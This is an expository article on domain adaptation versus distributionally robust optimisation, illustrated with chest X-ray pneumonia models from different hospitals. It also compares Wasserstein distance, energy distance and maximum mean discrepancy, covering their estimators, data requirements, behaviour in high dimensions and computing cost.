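# Domain adaptation and distributional robustness: their goals, the distances they use and the data they need

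## Two questions about data that change

A machine-learning model learns from a sample of past cases. Its error rate on such cases is a fair guide to its error rate on new ones only if the new ones come from the same distribution, and often they do not. Domain adaptation and distributional robustness are two sets of methods for dealing with this problem. In domain adaptation, the modeller has data from the new setting and uses it to change the model to do well there. In distributional robustness, the modeller specifies a range of possible settings, then calculates or tries to reduce the highest average error the model could have in any of them.

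Suppose a hospital trains a model on its own patients to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. A second hospital has agreed to run the model and has sent a few thousand of its own X-rays, without diagnoses. The first hospital then has an adaptation problem, because it knows where the model will be used and has some evidence about the patients there. If it instead plans to release the model without knowing who will use it, it has nothing to adapt to, and it is more sensible to study how badly the model might do at hospitals that could plausibly use it.

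Hospitals differ enough for this to matter. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on X-rays from either Mount Sinai Hospital in New York or the clinical center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on images from the other. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average, and 34.2% of its X-rays showed pneumonia; the NIH figures were 47 years and 1.2%. The Mount Sinai model had an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one) of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai images and 0.717 on NIH images. On images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, its AUC was 0.756. That is statistically indistinguishable from its AUC on new Mount Sinai images, but the test was weak because the Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia cases.

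### Domains, risk and ordinary training

A domain is a probability distribution over pairs $(X, Y)$ of an input and its label: here, the X-rays and diagnoses that one hospital's patients, staff and machines would go on producing. The source domain $S$ supplied the labelled training data. The target domain $T$ is the particular distribution on which the model is to run. A loss $\ell$ scores each prediction, for instance 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, and the risk of a model $h$ under a distribution $P$ is its expected loss there:

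$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(h(X), Y)\big].$$

With the 0–1 loss, a risk of 0.08 at a hospital means that the model misdiagnoses 8% of its patients in the long run.

Nobody can compute $R_S(h)$ exactly from a finite archive. Ordinary training therefore minimises the average loss on the $n$ labelled cases at hand, a procedure known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM):

$$\min_h \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i).$$

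For the hospital, this means choosing the model that makes the fewest mistakes on its own archive. Under ERM, any pattern that lowers the average error is worth learning, whatever its origin. Zech and colleagues also trained a network on Mount Sinai and NIH images together, and it reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals. But a trivial rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital reached 0.861, because pneumonia was much more common at one than the other. The joint network scored 0.805 and 0.733 within the two hospitals separately, and 0.815 in Indiana. It probably achieved much of its 0.931 by detecting which hospital an image came from.

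The values that a network computes in an inner layer are called its features, or its latent representation. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe a model as a feature extractor followed by a prediction head. This split is useful because many adaptation methods act on the feature extractor. In the pneumonia study, the network had an added inner layer that represented each X-ray with just 15 features.

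### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors as $P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$ or as $P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$, and each common kind of shift is a change in one of these factors.

- **Covariate shift**: $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ does not. The second hospital has older patients, but a patient with a given age and a given X-ray is as likely to have pneumonia there as here.
- **Label shift**: $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X\mid Y)$ does not. Pneumonia is commoner at the second hospital and looks the same on film.
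- **Conditional shift**: $P(X\mid Y)$ changes. The second hospital has a different scanner, so the same pneumonia looks different.

Some writers reserve "conditional shift" for a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, which others call concept shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) uses "anti-causal features shift" for a change in $P(X\mid Y)$ with the class proportions held fixed. It also points out that in healthcare several components usually change together. Mount Sinai and the NIH differed at least in the age of their patients and the prevalence of pneumonia, so neither of the first two definitions fully describes that case.

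### The two objectives

In adaptation there is one target, and the aim is the model with the lowest risk on it:

$$\min_{h} \; R_T(h).$$

In distributional robustness there is a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions, the ambiguity set (some papers call it an uncertainty set), and the quantity of interest is the worst risk over that set:

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} R_Q(h).$$

The supremum is the largest value that $R_Q(h)$ takes or approaches as $Q$ ranges over $\mathcal{U}$. One can measure it for a fixed $h$, as an auditor might for a model already on sale. Distributionally robust optimisation instead searches for the $h$ that makes it smallest. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) call the inner step, finding the supremum for a given $h$, "nature's subproblem", as though nature chose the distribution after seeing the decision. The two objectives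 are linked because $R_T(h)$ is at most the supremum if $T$ belongs to $\mathcal{U}$. If $T$ lies outside $\mathcal{U}$, $R_T(h)$ can exceed the supremum.

For example, suppose that hospitals differ only in the share of patients over 60, which is 20% at the source hospital. Model A errs on 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. Model B errs on 10% of younger patients and 12% of older ones.

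| | Source (20% over 60) | Older target (80% over 60) | Younger target (10% over 60) | Worst case over all age mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.0% | 17.0% | 6.5% | 20.0% |
| Model B | 10.4% | 11.6% | 10.2% | 12.0% |

ERM at the source picks A. Adaptation picks B for the older hospital and A for the younger one. Robust optimisation over all age mixes picks B without information about which hospital will use it. This protects against the worst mix, but if the younger hospital uses the model, its error is 3.7 percentage points higher than with A. The result also depends on the choice of $\mathcal{U}$. If the modeller had allowed only mixes with up to 30% of patients over 60, the worst-case errors would have been 9.5% for A and 10.6% for B, and robust optimisation would have picked A.

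### What data each goal requires

Unsupervised domain adaptation, the usual form of the problem, requires labelled data from $S$ and an unlabelled sample from $T$. Without target labels, the modeller cannot estimate $R_T(h)$ from the target sample alone. Every method of this kind therefore minimises a stand-in for the target risk, and its success depends on how good the stand-in is.

For robustness, the modeller needs labelled data from one distribution and a choice of $\mathcal{U}$, but no samples from any target. Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, give this as the advantage of a worst-case approach over adaptation, and it matters because target data are often unavailable. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, consider a diagnostic tool that will run in hospitals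 absent from the training data, and Butler and colleagues add that privacy law can hinder retraining on a new site's patients. The drawback is that the modeller must rely on human judgement about $\mathcal{U}$ in place of the missing data.

Methods for both goals use distances between distributions, such as maximum mean discrepancy, Wasserstein distance and energy distance. An adaptation method typically makes the distance between a source sample and a target sample small. A robustness method often uses a distance to define $\mathcal{U}$ as the set of all distributions within a given radius of the one sample available.

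Domain generalisation is a separate problem, in which the modeller trains on several source domains to do well on an unseen one. Unlike adaptation, it provides no target sample. It also differs from robustness because the modeller usually judges what may change from the differences among the sources, not from a stated $\mathcal{U}$.

A modeller can also combine adaptation and robustness. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) consider target samples that are too small to represent the target well. They allow the input distribution to vary within a small distance of the observed target inputs. In *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026) argue that adaptation often lacks worst-case guarantees, while robustness centred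 on the source ignores any available target data. Their ambiguity set contains only distributions that are close to both the source and a reference distribution, which combines the target's inputs with the source's relation between input and label.

### Large known shifts and limited unknown ones

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, put the practical difference this way: robust methods protect against small to medium unknown perturbations and become conservative for large ones, while adaptation can cope with a large shift so long as the two domains overlap. Reweighting, the oldest adaptation method, shows why. Under covariate shift,

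$$R_T(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim S}\left[\frac{p_T(X)}{p_S(X)}\,\ell(h(X),Y)\right],$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the densities of the inputs in the two domains. In the example above, the older target has four times the source's share of patients over 60 and a quarter of its share of younger ones. Weighting model A's errors at the source by 4 and by ¼ gives $0.2 \times 4 \times 20\% + 0.8 \times \tfrac14 \times 5\% = 17\%$, exactly its risk at the target. The shift is large and the correction is exact, because the target's unlabelled records show what the age mix is. The method fails if the source has no patients over 60 at all, since no weight can recover errors that nobody observed.

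Two domains are less likely to overlap in their images than in their patients' ages. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. If a classifier can separate two sets of images almost perfectly, the sets hardly overlap as raw pixels, which is one reason to compare domains by their features instead.

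For robustness the difficulty is that protection against an unknown shift gets more expensive as the shift grows, and more source data do not help. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann work through the simplest case, a confidence interval for the mean of a normal variable with variance 1. The interval must hold for every distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence $\delta$ (one measure of how far one distribution departs from another) of the one that produced the data. Its half-width is

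$$\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\sqrt{n}} + \sqrt{2\delta},$$

where $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is the usual normal quantile, 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 10,000 observations the first term is about 0.02. With $\delta = 0.02$ the second is 0.2, ten times as large, and it stays at 0.2 however many observations come in.

So robustness guarantees mostly concern limited shifts, and Subbaswamy and colleagues object that a method designed for shifts up to a preset size offers no guarantee beyond that size. In the age example, a modeller who had allowed for at most 30% of patients over 60 would have expected no more than 9.5% error from model A, but the error at the older hospital would have been 17%. A partial solution is to limit the kind of change instead of its size. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Hospitals differ by an unknown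 amount in how readily they prescribe aspirin to smokers, but cancer has the same effect on chest pain everywhere. A model whose predictions do not depend on the prescribing policy is safe however much that policy changes, but not if something else changes.

### Why neither goal is possible without assumptions

Suppose no assumption links $T$ to $S$. Let $T_1$ be a possible target, and let $T_2$ have the same X-rays with every diagnosis reversed. The source data and the unlabelled target sample are the same in both cases, so any method must return the same $h$. Each prediction that is right under $T_1$ is wrong under $T_2$, so $R_{T_1}(h) + R_{T_2}(h) = 1$ under the 0–1 loss. The model therefore does no better than chance on at least one of the two targets, and only an assumption can rule that target out.

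Covariate shift seems a natural assumption, but it is not enough to guarantee that domain adaptation will succeed. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies it alongside two other assumptions: that the input distributions are similar, and that some single classifier in the class under consideration has low error on both domains. The paper proves that covariate shift and only one of these cannot guarantee success for any algorithm without target labels. It also gives pairs of tasks that are indistinguishable from the available data, where reweighting greatly improves the model in one task and makes it much worse in the other.

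Butler and colleagues give a fictional example of how reweighting can fail. A sepsis model loses accuracy at a second hospital, where the inputs have a different distribution, and importance weighting barely helps. The second hospital uses different monitoring equipment, which changes the relation between recorded vital signs and sepsis, so the right remedy is to recalibrate the measurements. The unlabelled inputs could differ whether or not this relation had changed. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar note that one cannot verify covariate shift or label shift without labels from the target.

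Robustness without assumptions fails more quickly. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution, it contains one that puts all its weight on a single case which $h$ gets wrong. The worst-case risk is then 1 for every model, so minimising it is pointless. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, therefore require any study of robustness to specify what the model is robust against. That specification is an assumption, and unlabelled data from the target cannot fully confirm it. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar have such data, but they still treat the target's membership in their ambiguity set as a modelling condition, because membership depends partly on a distribution's labels.

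## Three distances between distributions and the data they need

A hospital that receives a second hospital's X-rays may want to know how much the two collections differ. A modeller who trains a network to represent both collections similarly needs this measurement at every training step. The usual measures are Wasserstein distance, energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Each gives a single number, but they behave differently when the collections are far apart, and Wasserstein distance can take far more data to estimate than the other two.

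Let $P$ and $Q$ be the two distributions of inputs. Let $X$ and $X'$ be independent draws from $P$, and let $Z$ and $Z'$ be independent draws from $Q$. The samples are $x_1,\dots,x_m$ from $P$ and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ from $Q$. As a small example, let the source sample be 0 and 1 and the target sample be 2 and 3.

### Definitions and estimators

Wasserstein-1 distance treats each distribution as a pile of mass and asks for the cheapest way to turn one pile into the other:

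$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Z)\sim\pi}\,\|X-Z\|.$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all joint distributions with marginals $P$ and $Q$. Each such $\pi$ is a transport plan, which states how much mass goes from each place to each other place, and $W_1$ is the average distance travelled under the best plan. For two samples the plan is a table of weights:

$$\widehat W_1=\min_{\pi_{ij}\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,\|x_i-z_j\|,\qquad \sum_j\pi_{ij}=\tfrac1m,\quad \sum_i\pi_{ij}=\tfrac1n.$$

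If the data are single numbers and the samples have equal size, the best plan is to sort both samples and match them in order. In the example, 0 goes to 2 and 1 goes to 3, so $\widehat W_1=2$.

Energy distance needs no plan. It compares the typical distance between the two distributions with the typical distance inside each:

$$D_E(P,Q)=2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Z\|-\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|-\mathbb{E}\|Z-Z'\|.$$

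If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, the average distance between a point from $P$ and a point from $Q$ equals the average distance between two points from either distribution, so the terms cancel. Otherwise the energy distance is positive, provided that both distributions have finite means. The estimator replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of sample points. In the example, the four distances between source and target points are 2, 3, 1 and 2, with mean 2. The four ordered pairs within the source sample, which include each point paired with itself, have distances 0, 1, 1 and 0, with mean 0.5. The target sample gives the same mean, so the estimated energy distance is $2\times2-0.5-0.5=3$.

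MMD starts from a kernel $k(x,y)$, a score for how similar two inputs are. The most common is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y)=\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which equals 1 for identical points and is close to 0 for points several widths $\sigma$ apart. Behind every valid ("positive definite") kernel stands a map $\varphi$ into a space, usually with infinitely many dimensions, where $k(x,y)$ is the inner product of $\varphi(x)$ and $\varphi(y)$. MMD is the distance between the averages of the two distributions in that space. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, expand the square to get a formula that uses the kernel alone:

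$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\big\|\mathbb{E}\,\varphi(X)-\mathbb{E}\,\varphi(Z)\big\|^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Z,Z')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Z).$$

$\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is the sum of the mean similarities within each distribution, minus twice the mean similarity across them. With $\sigma=1$, the mean similarity within each sample of the example is 0.803 and the mean similarity across them is 0.222, so $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is about 1.16.

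Both of these last estimates count self-pairs, which makes them too large on average, because a point is always at distance 0 from itself. Leaving the self-pairs out removes the bias:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2_u=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(z_i,z_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,z_j).$$

*Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) gives the matching estimator for energy distance and its generalisations. In the example, the unbiased estimates are 2 for energy distance and 0.77 for $\mathrm{MMD}^2$. An unbiased estimate can fall below zero, although the true distance cannot. For instance, if both samples are {0, 1}, the unbiased energy distance is −1. The choice between biased and unbiased estimates matters for the small batches used in training, but hardly matters with thousands of points, because self-pairs are only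 one in $m$ of the pairs inside a sample.

### The largest gap between two averages

Wasserstein-1 and MMD look unrelated in these formulas, but both are instances of one definition. Take any function $f$ of the input, such as the mean brightness of an X-ray. If two hospitals have the same distribution of X-rays, $f$ has the same average at both. A distance can therefore be the largest gap in averages over some class $\mathcal F$ of test functions:

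$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\big(\mathbb{E}\,f(X)-\mathbb{E}\,f(Z)\big).$$

Statisticians call a distance of this form an integral probability metric. Wasserstein-1 has this form by the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, with $\mathcal F$ containing every function with slope at most 1, meaning $|f(x)-f(y)|\le\|x-y\|$ for all $x$ and $y$. In the example, $f(x)=-x$ has an average of −0.5 on the source and −2.5 on the target. The gap is 2, which equals the cost of the best transport plan.

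For MMD, $\mathcal F$ contains the functions $f(x)=\langle w,\varphi(x)\rangle$ with $\|w\|\le1$, which for a Gaussian kernel are smooth and take values between −1 and 1. The function that attains the largest gap is called the witness function, and its value at each point $t$ is proportional to $\mathbb{E}\,k(X,t)-\mathbb{E}\,k(Z,t)$. In the example it has a hump around 0 and 1 and a trough around 2 and 3. Gretton and colleagues plot it for a harder case, a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. The witness function is negative at the Laplace distribution's sharper peak and in its heavier tails, and positive in between.

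The class of test functions has to be large enough to separate any two different distributions and small enough for a finite sample to give a good estimate. A kernel whose class meets the first condition is called characteristic. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but a polynomial kernel of degree two is not, because its test functions are quadratics and its MMD is therefore zero for any two distributions with the same means, variances and covariances. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) points out that MMD can fail to be a proper metric only by being zero for two different distributions.

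### Energy distance is an MMD

Put $k(x,y)=-\|x-y\|$ into the formula for $\mathrm{MMD}^2$. The result is

$$-\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|-\mathbb{E}\|Z-Z'\|+2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Z\|=D_E(P,Q).$$

So MMD squared equals energy distance when negative distance is the measure of similarity. This derivation has one gap, because $-\|x-y\|$ is not positive definite, as a valid kernel must be. Under a valid kernel, every point has a non-negative similarity to itself, and if that similarity is 0, the point has similarity 0 to every other point. Under $-\|x-y\|$, every point has similarity 0 to itself but a negative similarity to every other point.

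Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, close the gap by picking any fixed point $z_0$ and using

$$k(x,y)=\tfrac12\big(\|x-z_0\|+\|y-z_0\|-\|x-y\|\big),$$

which is positive definite. The two extra terms each depend on one argument only, and they cancel in $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ because both distributions have total mass 1. What remains is half of the expression above, so under this convention

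$$D_E(P,Q)=2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q).$$

The factor of two comes from the ½ in the kernel, which the paper includes for convenience. In the example, with $z_0=0$, this kernel is the smaller of $x$ and $y$. Its averages are 0.25 within the source, 2.25 within the target and 0.5 between the two, so $\mathrm{MMD}^2=0.25+2.25-1=1.5$, half the energy distance of 3. A later line in the paper gives MMD as half the square root of the energy distance, but by the theorem it is the square root of half the energy distance.

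In one dimension, half the energy distance is the Cramér distance, $\int(F_P-F_Q)^2\,dx$, where $F_P$ and $F_Q$ are the cumulative distribution functions. Wasserstein-1 is the area between the same two curves, $\int|F_P-F_Q|\,dx$. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, note that some authors call $D_E$ the squared energy distance. Because conventions differ, anyone comparing published values has to check which quantity was reported.

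Conversely, any kernel $k$ defines a ground distance between points, $\rho(x,y)=k(x,x)+k(y,y)-2k(x,y)$, and the energy distance computed with $\rho$ is twice the $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ computed with $k$. Ordinary energy distance is therefore one member of a large family, and Sejdinovic and colleagues found that other members can give more sensitive tests. Some members use $\|x-y\|^q$ as the ground distance, with $0<q\le2$. At $q=2$ the energy distance is twice the squared distance between the means, so detecting any other difference between the distributions requires $q<2$.

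### When the target moves far away

Suppose the target sample is {12, 13} instead of {2, 3}.

| Target sample | Wasserstein-1 | Energy distance | MMD², Gaussian kernel of width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 3} | 2 | 3 | 1.16 |
| {12, 13} | 12 | 23 | 1.61 |

The first two distances grow in step with the move, but the Gaussian MMD barely changes, because only its cross term depends on where the target is. At {2, 3} the cross term subtracts 0.44 from the total. At {12, 13} the similarity between any source point and any target point is practically zero, so $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is the sum of the two within-sample averages, 0.803 each. It would still be 1.61 if the target were at a million. The ground distance is limited in the same way. For a Gaussian kernel, $\rho(x,y)=2-2k(x,y)$, so the Gaussian MMD is an energy distance in a space where no two points are more than 2 apart.

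This is a problem for any method that reduces the distance by gradient descent. If the whole target sample shifts to the right, energy distance rises by 2 per unit of shift and Wasserstein-1 by 1, whether the sample starts at {2, 3} or at {12, 13}. The slope of the Gaussian $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is 0.59 at {2, 3} and about $3\times10^{-26}$ at {12, 13}. At {12, 13}, the $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ value correctly shows that the samples differ, but its gradient is too small to move them together.

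A wider kernel helps. Gretton and colleagues set $\sigma$ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, a rule known as the median heuristic. This is a compromise, because the distance becomes uninformative if $\sigma$ is very small or very large. For {0, 1} and {12, 13} the median is 11.5, which gives a usable slope of about 0.10 at {12, 13}.

The heuristic can rank targets in the wrong order because it can set a different kernel width for each one. For the nearer target, {2, 3}, the median is 1.5. With each width set by the heuristic, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is 0.92 for the near target and 0.84 for the far one, even though the far one is six times as far away. MMD values are comparable only if the kernel is the same, so a hospital that wants to rank several new sites by their distance from its own data should use one width for all of them.

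Wasserstein and energy distance have no width to choose, but they depend on the distance between individual inputs, called the ground metric, and can only be as meaningful as that metric. If each record holds a patient's age in years and temperature in degrees Celsius, Euclidean distance treats a ten-year gap in age like a ten-degree gap in temperature, and recording age in months would change the result. A common fix is to rescale each variable to unit variance. The problem is worse for images, because an X-ray shifted sideways by a few pixels can be further from the original, pixel by pixel, than another patient's X-ray is.

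### Divergences that need overlap

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure behind the confidence interval of Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann, belongs to a different family, the f-divergences. These depend on the ratio of the two densities $p$ and $q$:

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\left[f\!\left(\frac{p(Z)}{q(Z)}\right)\right],$$

for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. KL divergence uses $f(t)=t\log t$ and total variation uses $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$. Nothing in the formula refers to how far apart two outcomes are. KL divergence is infinite as soon as $P$ puts mass where $Q$ has none. For the source {0, 1} it is infinite whether the target is {2, 3} or {12, 13}, and total variation is at its maximum of 1 in both cases. If two distributions do not overlap, these measures cannot register that one target is nearer than another, and they give no useful gradient for moving the target closer.

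Two sets of continuous measurements almost never share an exact value, so the total variation between the raw samples is 1 even if they come from identical distributions. Total variation is also an integral probability metric, and it is the only f-divergence that is one, according to a result that Sejdinovic and colleagues cite. Its test functions can take any values between 0 and 1 and can change abruptly. One such function equals 1 at every source point and 0 at every target point, which makes the gap in averages 1. Wasserstein distance and MMD restrict the smoothness of their test functions, which excludes such functions or limits their effect.

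Estimating an f-divergence from samples therefore requires smoothing the data first. One way is to estimate the two densities, but according to Gretton and colleagues, the error of a kernel density estimate falls only at the rate $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ in $d$ dimensions. Halving that error takes about 27 times as much data in 15 dimensions and $2^{26}$ (about 67 million) times as much in 100 dimensions. Another way is to train a classifier to tell the two samples apart, as many adaptation networks do.

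KL divergence is useful when the distributions overlap. It leads directly to maximum-likelihood training, and it does not depend on the units of measurement. But the distributions of raw images from two hospitals may hardly overlap, as with Zech and colleagues' X-rays, and an f-divergence between them is then near its maximum from the start.

### Two samples, without labels or pairs

All three distances require a sample from $P$ and a sample from $Q$, but no labels, because none of the formulas use the diagnoses. The samples don't need to be paired either, so nobody has to X-ray the same patient at both hospitals or match each patient at one with a similar patient at the other. A Wasserstein plan does match points, but the algorithm finds the matching from the inputs.

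In some fields, paired data cannot be collected. In *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025) study how switching off genes changes a cell's activity. The measurement destroys the cell, so no cell can be measured both before and after the change. They train a network to turn the distribution of readings under one condition into the distribution under another, and they compare simulated with real cells using the energy score. The average energy score exceeds its best possible average by half the energy distance between the two distributions. Training needs unpaired populations of cells from each condition.

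Samples of unequal size are no obstacle, though the smaller one limits the accuracy. For a kernel with values between 0 and $K$, Gretton and colleagues prove that the estimate with self-pairs satisfies

$$\Pr\Big\{\big|\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}-\mathrm{MMD}\big|>2\big(\sqrt{K/m}+\sqrt{K/n}\big)+\varepsilon\Big\}\le 2\exp\!\left(\frac{-\varepsilon^2mn}{2K(m+n)}\right).$$

Suppose the first hospital has 50,000 X-rays, the second has sent 3,000, and the kernel is Gaussian, so $K=1$. The bound then puts the estimated MMD (not squared) within 0.097 of the true one with 95% probability. Unlimited data from the first hospital would only reduce this margin to 0.086. Gretton and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative, so the actual error is probably smaller.

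### How the error depends on dimension

The number of dimensions does not appear in that bound, so the error of the estimated MMD falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ whether each data point is a list of three blood tests or an image with a million pixels. *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics* (2024) extends a result of the same type to energy distance through its kernel. A Gaussian kernel has a fixed upper limit but distances do not, which complicates the extension. If all the data lie in a region of diameter $D$, the kernel of Sejdinovic and colleagues has values between 0 and $D$, so the bound above holds with $K=D$. The diameter of a $d$-dimensional unit cube is $\sqrt d$, so dimension has a moderate effect on the bound for energy distance.

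Wasserstein distance is much harder to estimate in high dimensions. In one dimension there is no difficulty. A sample's cumulative distribution function has a standard error of at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$ at every point, so for data in an interval of length $L$, the expected area between the sample's curve and the true one is at most $L/(2\sqrt n)$. In $d$ dimensions, a short argument about volume shows what goes wrong. Let both hospitals have exactly the same distribution, uniform over a cube with sides of length 1, and let each supply $n$ points. Put a small cube of half-width $r$ around every target point. Together these cubes fill a volume of at most $n(2r)^d$, and with $r=\tfrac12(2n)^{-1/d}$ that is half of the whole. At least half of the source mass, on average, then has to travel further than $r$ to reach any target point, so

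$$\mathbb{E}\,\widehat W_1\;\ge\;\tfrac14\,(2n)^{-1/d},$$

although the true distance is zero.

With $d=15$, the number of features in the pneumonia network, the floor is 0.15 with 1,000 points from each hospital and 0.095 with a million. Halving the floor takes $2^{15}$, or 32,768, times as many points. For images with a million pixels, the distance is easier to estimate than the formula suggests if the images vary in only a few ways. Even so, an estimated Wasserstein distance of 0.15 between two hospitals means little without the same estimate for two random halves of one hospital's data.

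### A small error does not make a good test

Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argue in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that estimating the MMD accurately in any number of dimensions doesn't ensure that a test based on it works equally well in all of them. The test's power, which is how often it detects a real difference, is a separate matter. A common test pools the two samples, randomly splits them into two groups many times, and declares a difference if the original MMD is larger than, say, 95% of the values from the random splits. This test can miss a real difference if the true MMD is too close to zero, even when the estimate is accurate in absolute terms.

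How power changes with dimension depends on how the difference between the distributions changes as dimensions are added. An example is two normal distributions in $d$ dimensions with identity covariance, one of which has its mean at the origin. If the other mean is at $(1,0,\dots,0)$, the KL divergence stays at ½ as $d$ grows. Reddi and colleagues consider this comparison fair because added dimensions make the problem neither easier nor harder in information terms, and they show that power then falls with dimension at every kernel width they tried. If the other mean is at $(1,1,\dots,1)$, every added dimension brings new evidence, and the KL divergence grows as $d/2$. Gretton and colleagues used this setup in one experiment with up to 2,500 dimensions, and power hardly fell.

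Their approximation for the population value explains why. With variance 1 in each direction and means a distance $\|\Delta\|$ apart,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{\sigma^2\,(1+2/\sigma^2)^{d/2+1}}.$$

The median heuristic selects a width of order $\sqrt d$, which makes $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ roughly $\|\Delta\|^2/\big((d+2)e\big)$. For a shift of 1, that is about 0.03 in 10 dimensions, 0.0036 in 100 and 0.0004 in 1,000. This $1/d$ rate is the best available in the example. A width fixed at 1 gives about $4\times10^{-25}$ in 100 dimensions. The heuristic is not always a good choice, though. For Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel, it makes the population value shrink exponentially with dimension, and much larger widths do better.

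Reddi and colleagues leave a full theory to later work. The same weakness affects distance-based tests of independence between two variables, a closely related problem. In simulations by Reddi and colleagues, correcting the statistic's bias did not restore power. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) describes an extreme case, in which a distance-based test of independence has only trivial power if the dependence is nonlinear and the components are uncorrelated.

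Wasserstein distance fails in high dimensions because its estimation error grows, rather than because the signal shrinks. For two normal distributions with identity covariance whose means differ by 1, $W_1$ is exactly 1 in every dimension, because the best transport plan shifts all the mass by 1. But in 100 dimensions, two points drawn from the same distribution are typically about 14 apart, so the estimate $\widehat W_1$ from samples of ordinary size is of that order whether or not the means differ.

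For a given amount of data, a test can guarantee detection of only some kinds of difference between distributions, and the user has to assume that the real difference is of such a kind. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this by drawing $m^2$ observations from $P$ and letting $Q$ be the distribution that picks one of them at random. A sample of $m$ observations from $Q$ has no repeats with probability of about 0.6, and a sample without repeats is indistinguishable from a sample of $P$. Yet if $P$ is continuous, the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is 1.

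### Computing cost and cheaper versions

Computing MMD or energy distance takes time proportional to the square of the sample size. With 10,000 points in each sample, there are about 200 million distinct pairs. Gretton and colleagues also give an estimator that takes two points from each sample, computes four kernel values from them, and repeats with new points. For the same samples, it needs only 20,000 kernel evaluations, and it can run on a stream of data with almost no memory. Its variance is higher, so it suits cases in which data are plentiful and computing time is short.

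Computing a Wasserstein distance exactly requires sorting the points in one dimension and solving an assignment problem in higher dimensions. Standard algorithms for the assignment problem take time of order $n^3$ for $n$ points, or about $10^{12}$ steps for 10,000 points. Several substitutes exist because this computation is slow and because estimates of the distance converge slowly as the sample grows.

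The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both samples onto a random line, computes the one-dimensional distance by sorting, and averages over many lines. Each projection has the good one-dimensional error rate, but a shift along one coordinate is small when projected onto most lines. In 100 dimensions, if the means are a distance of 1 apart, the average shift along a random line is about 0.08. Slicing therefore improves accuracy but weakens the signal, much as MMD does. Energy distance is already, up to a constant, the average of one-dimensional energy distances over all lines, because the average length of a vector's projection onto a random line is a fixed multiple of its full length.

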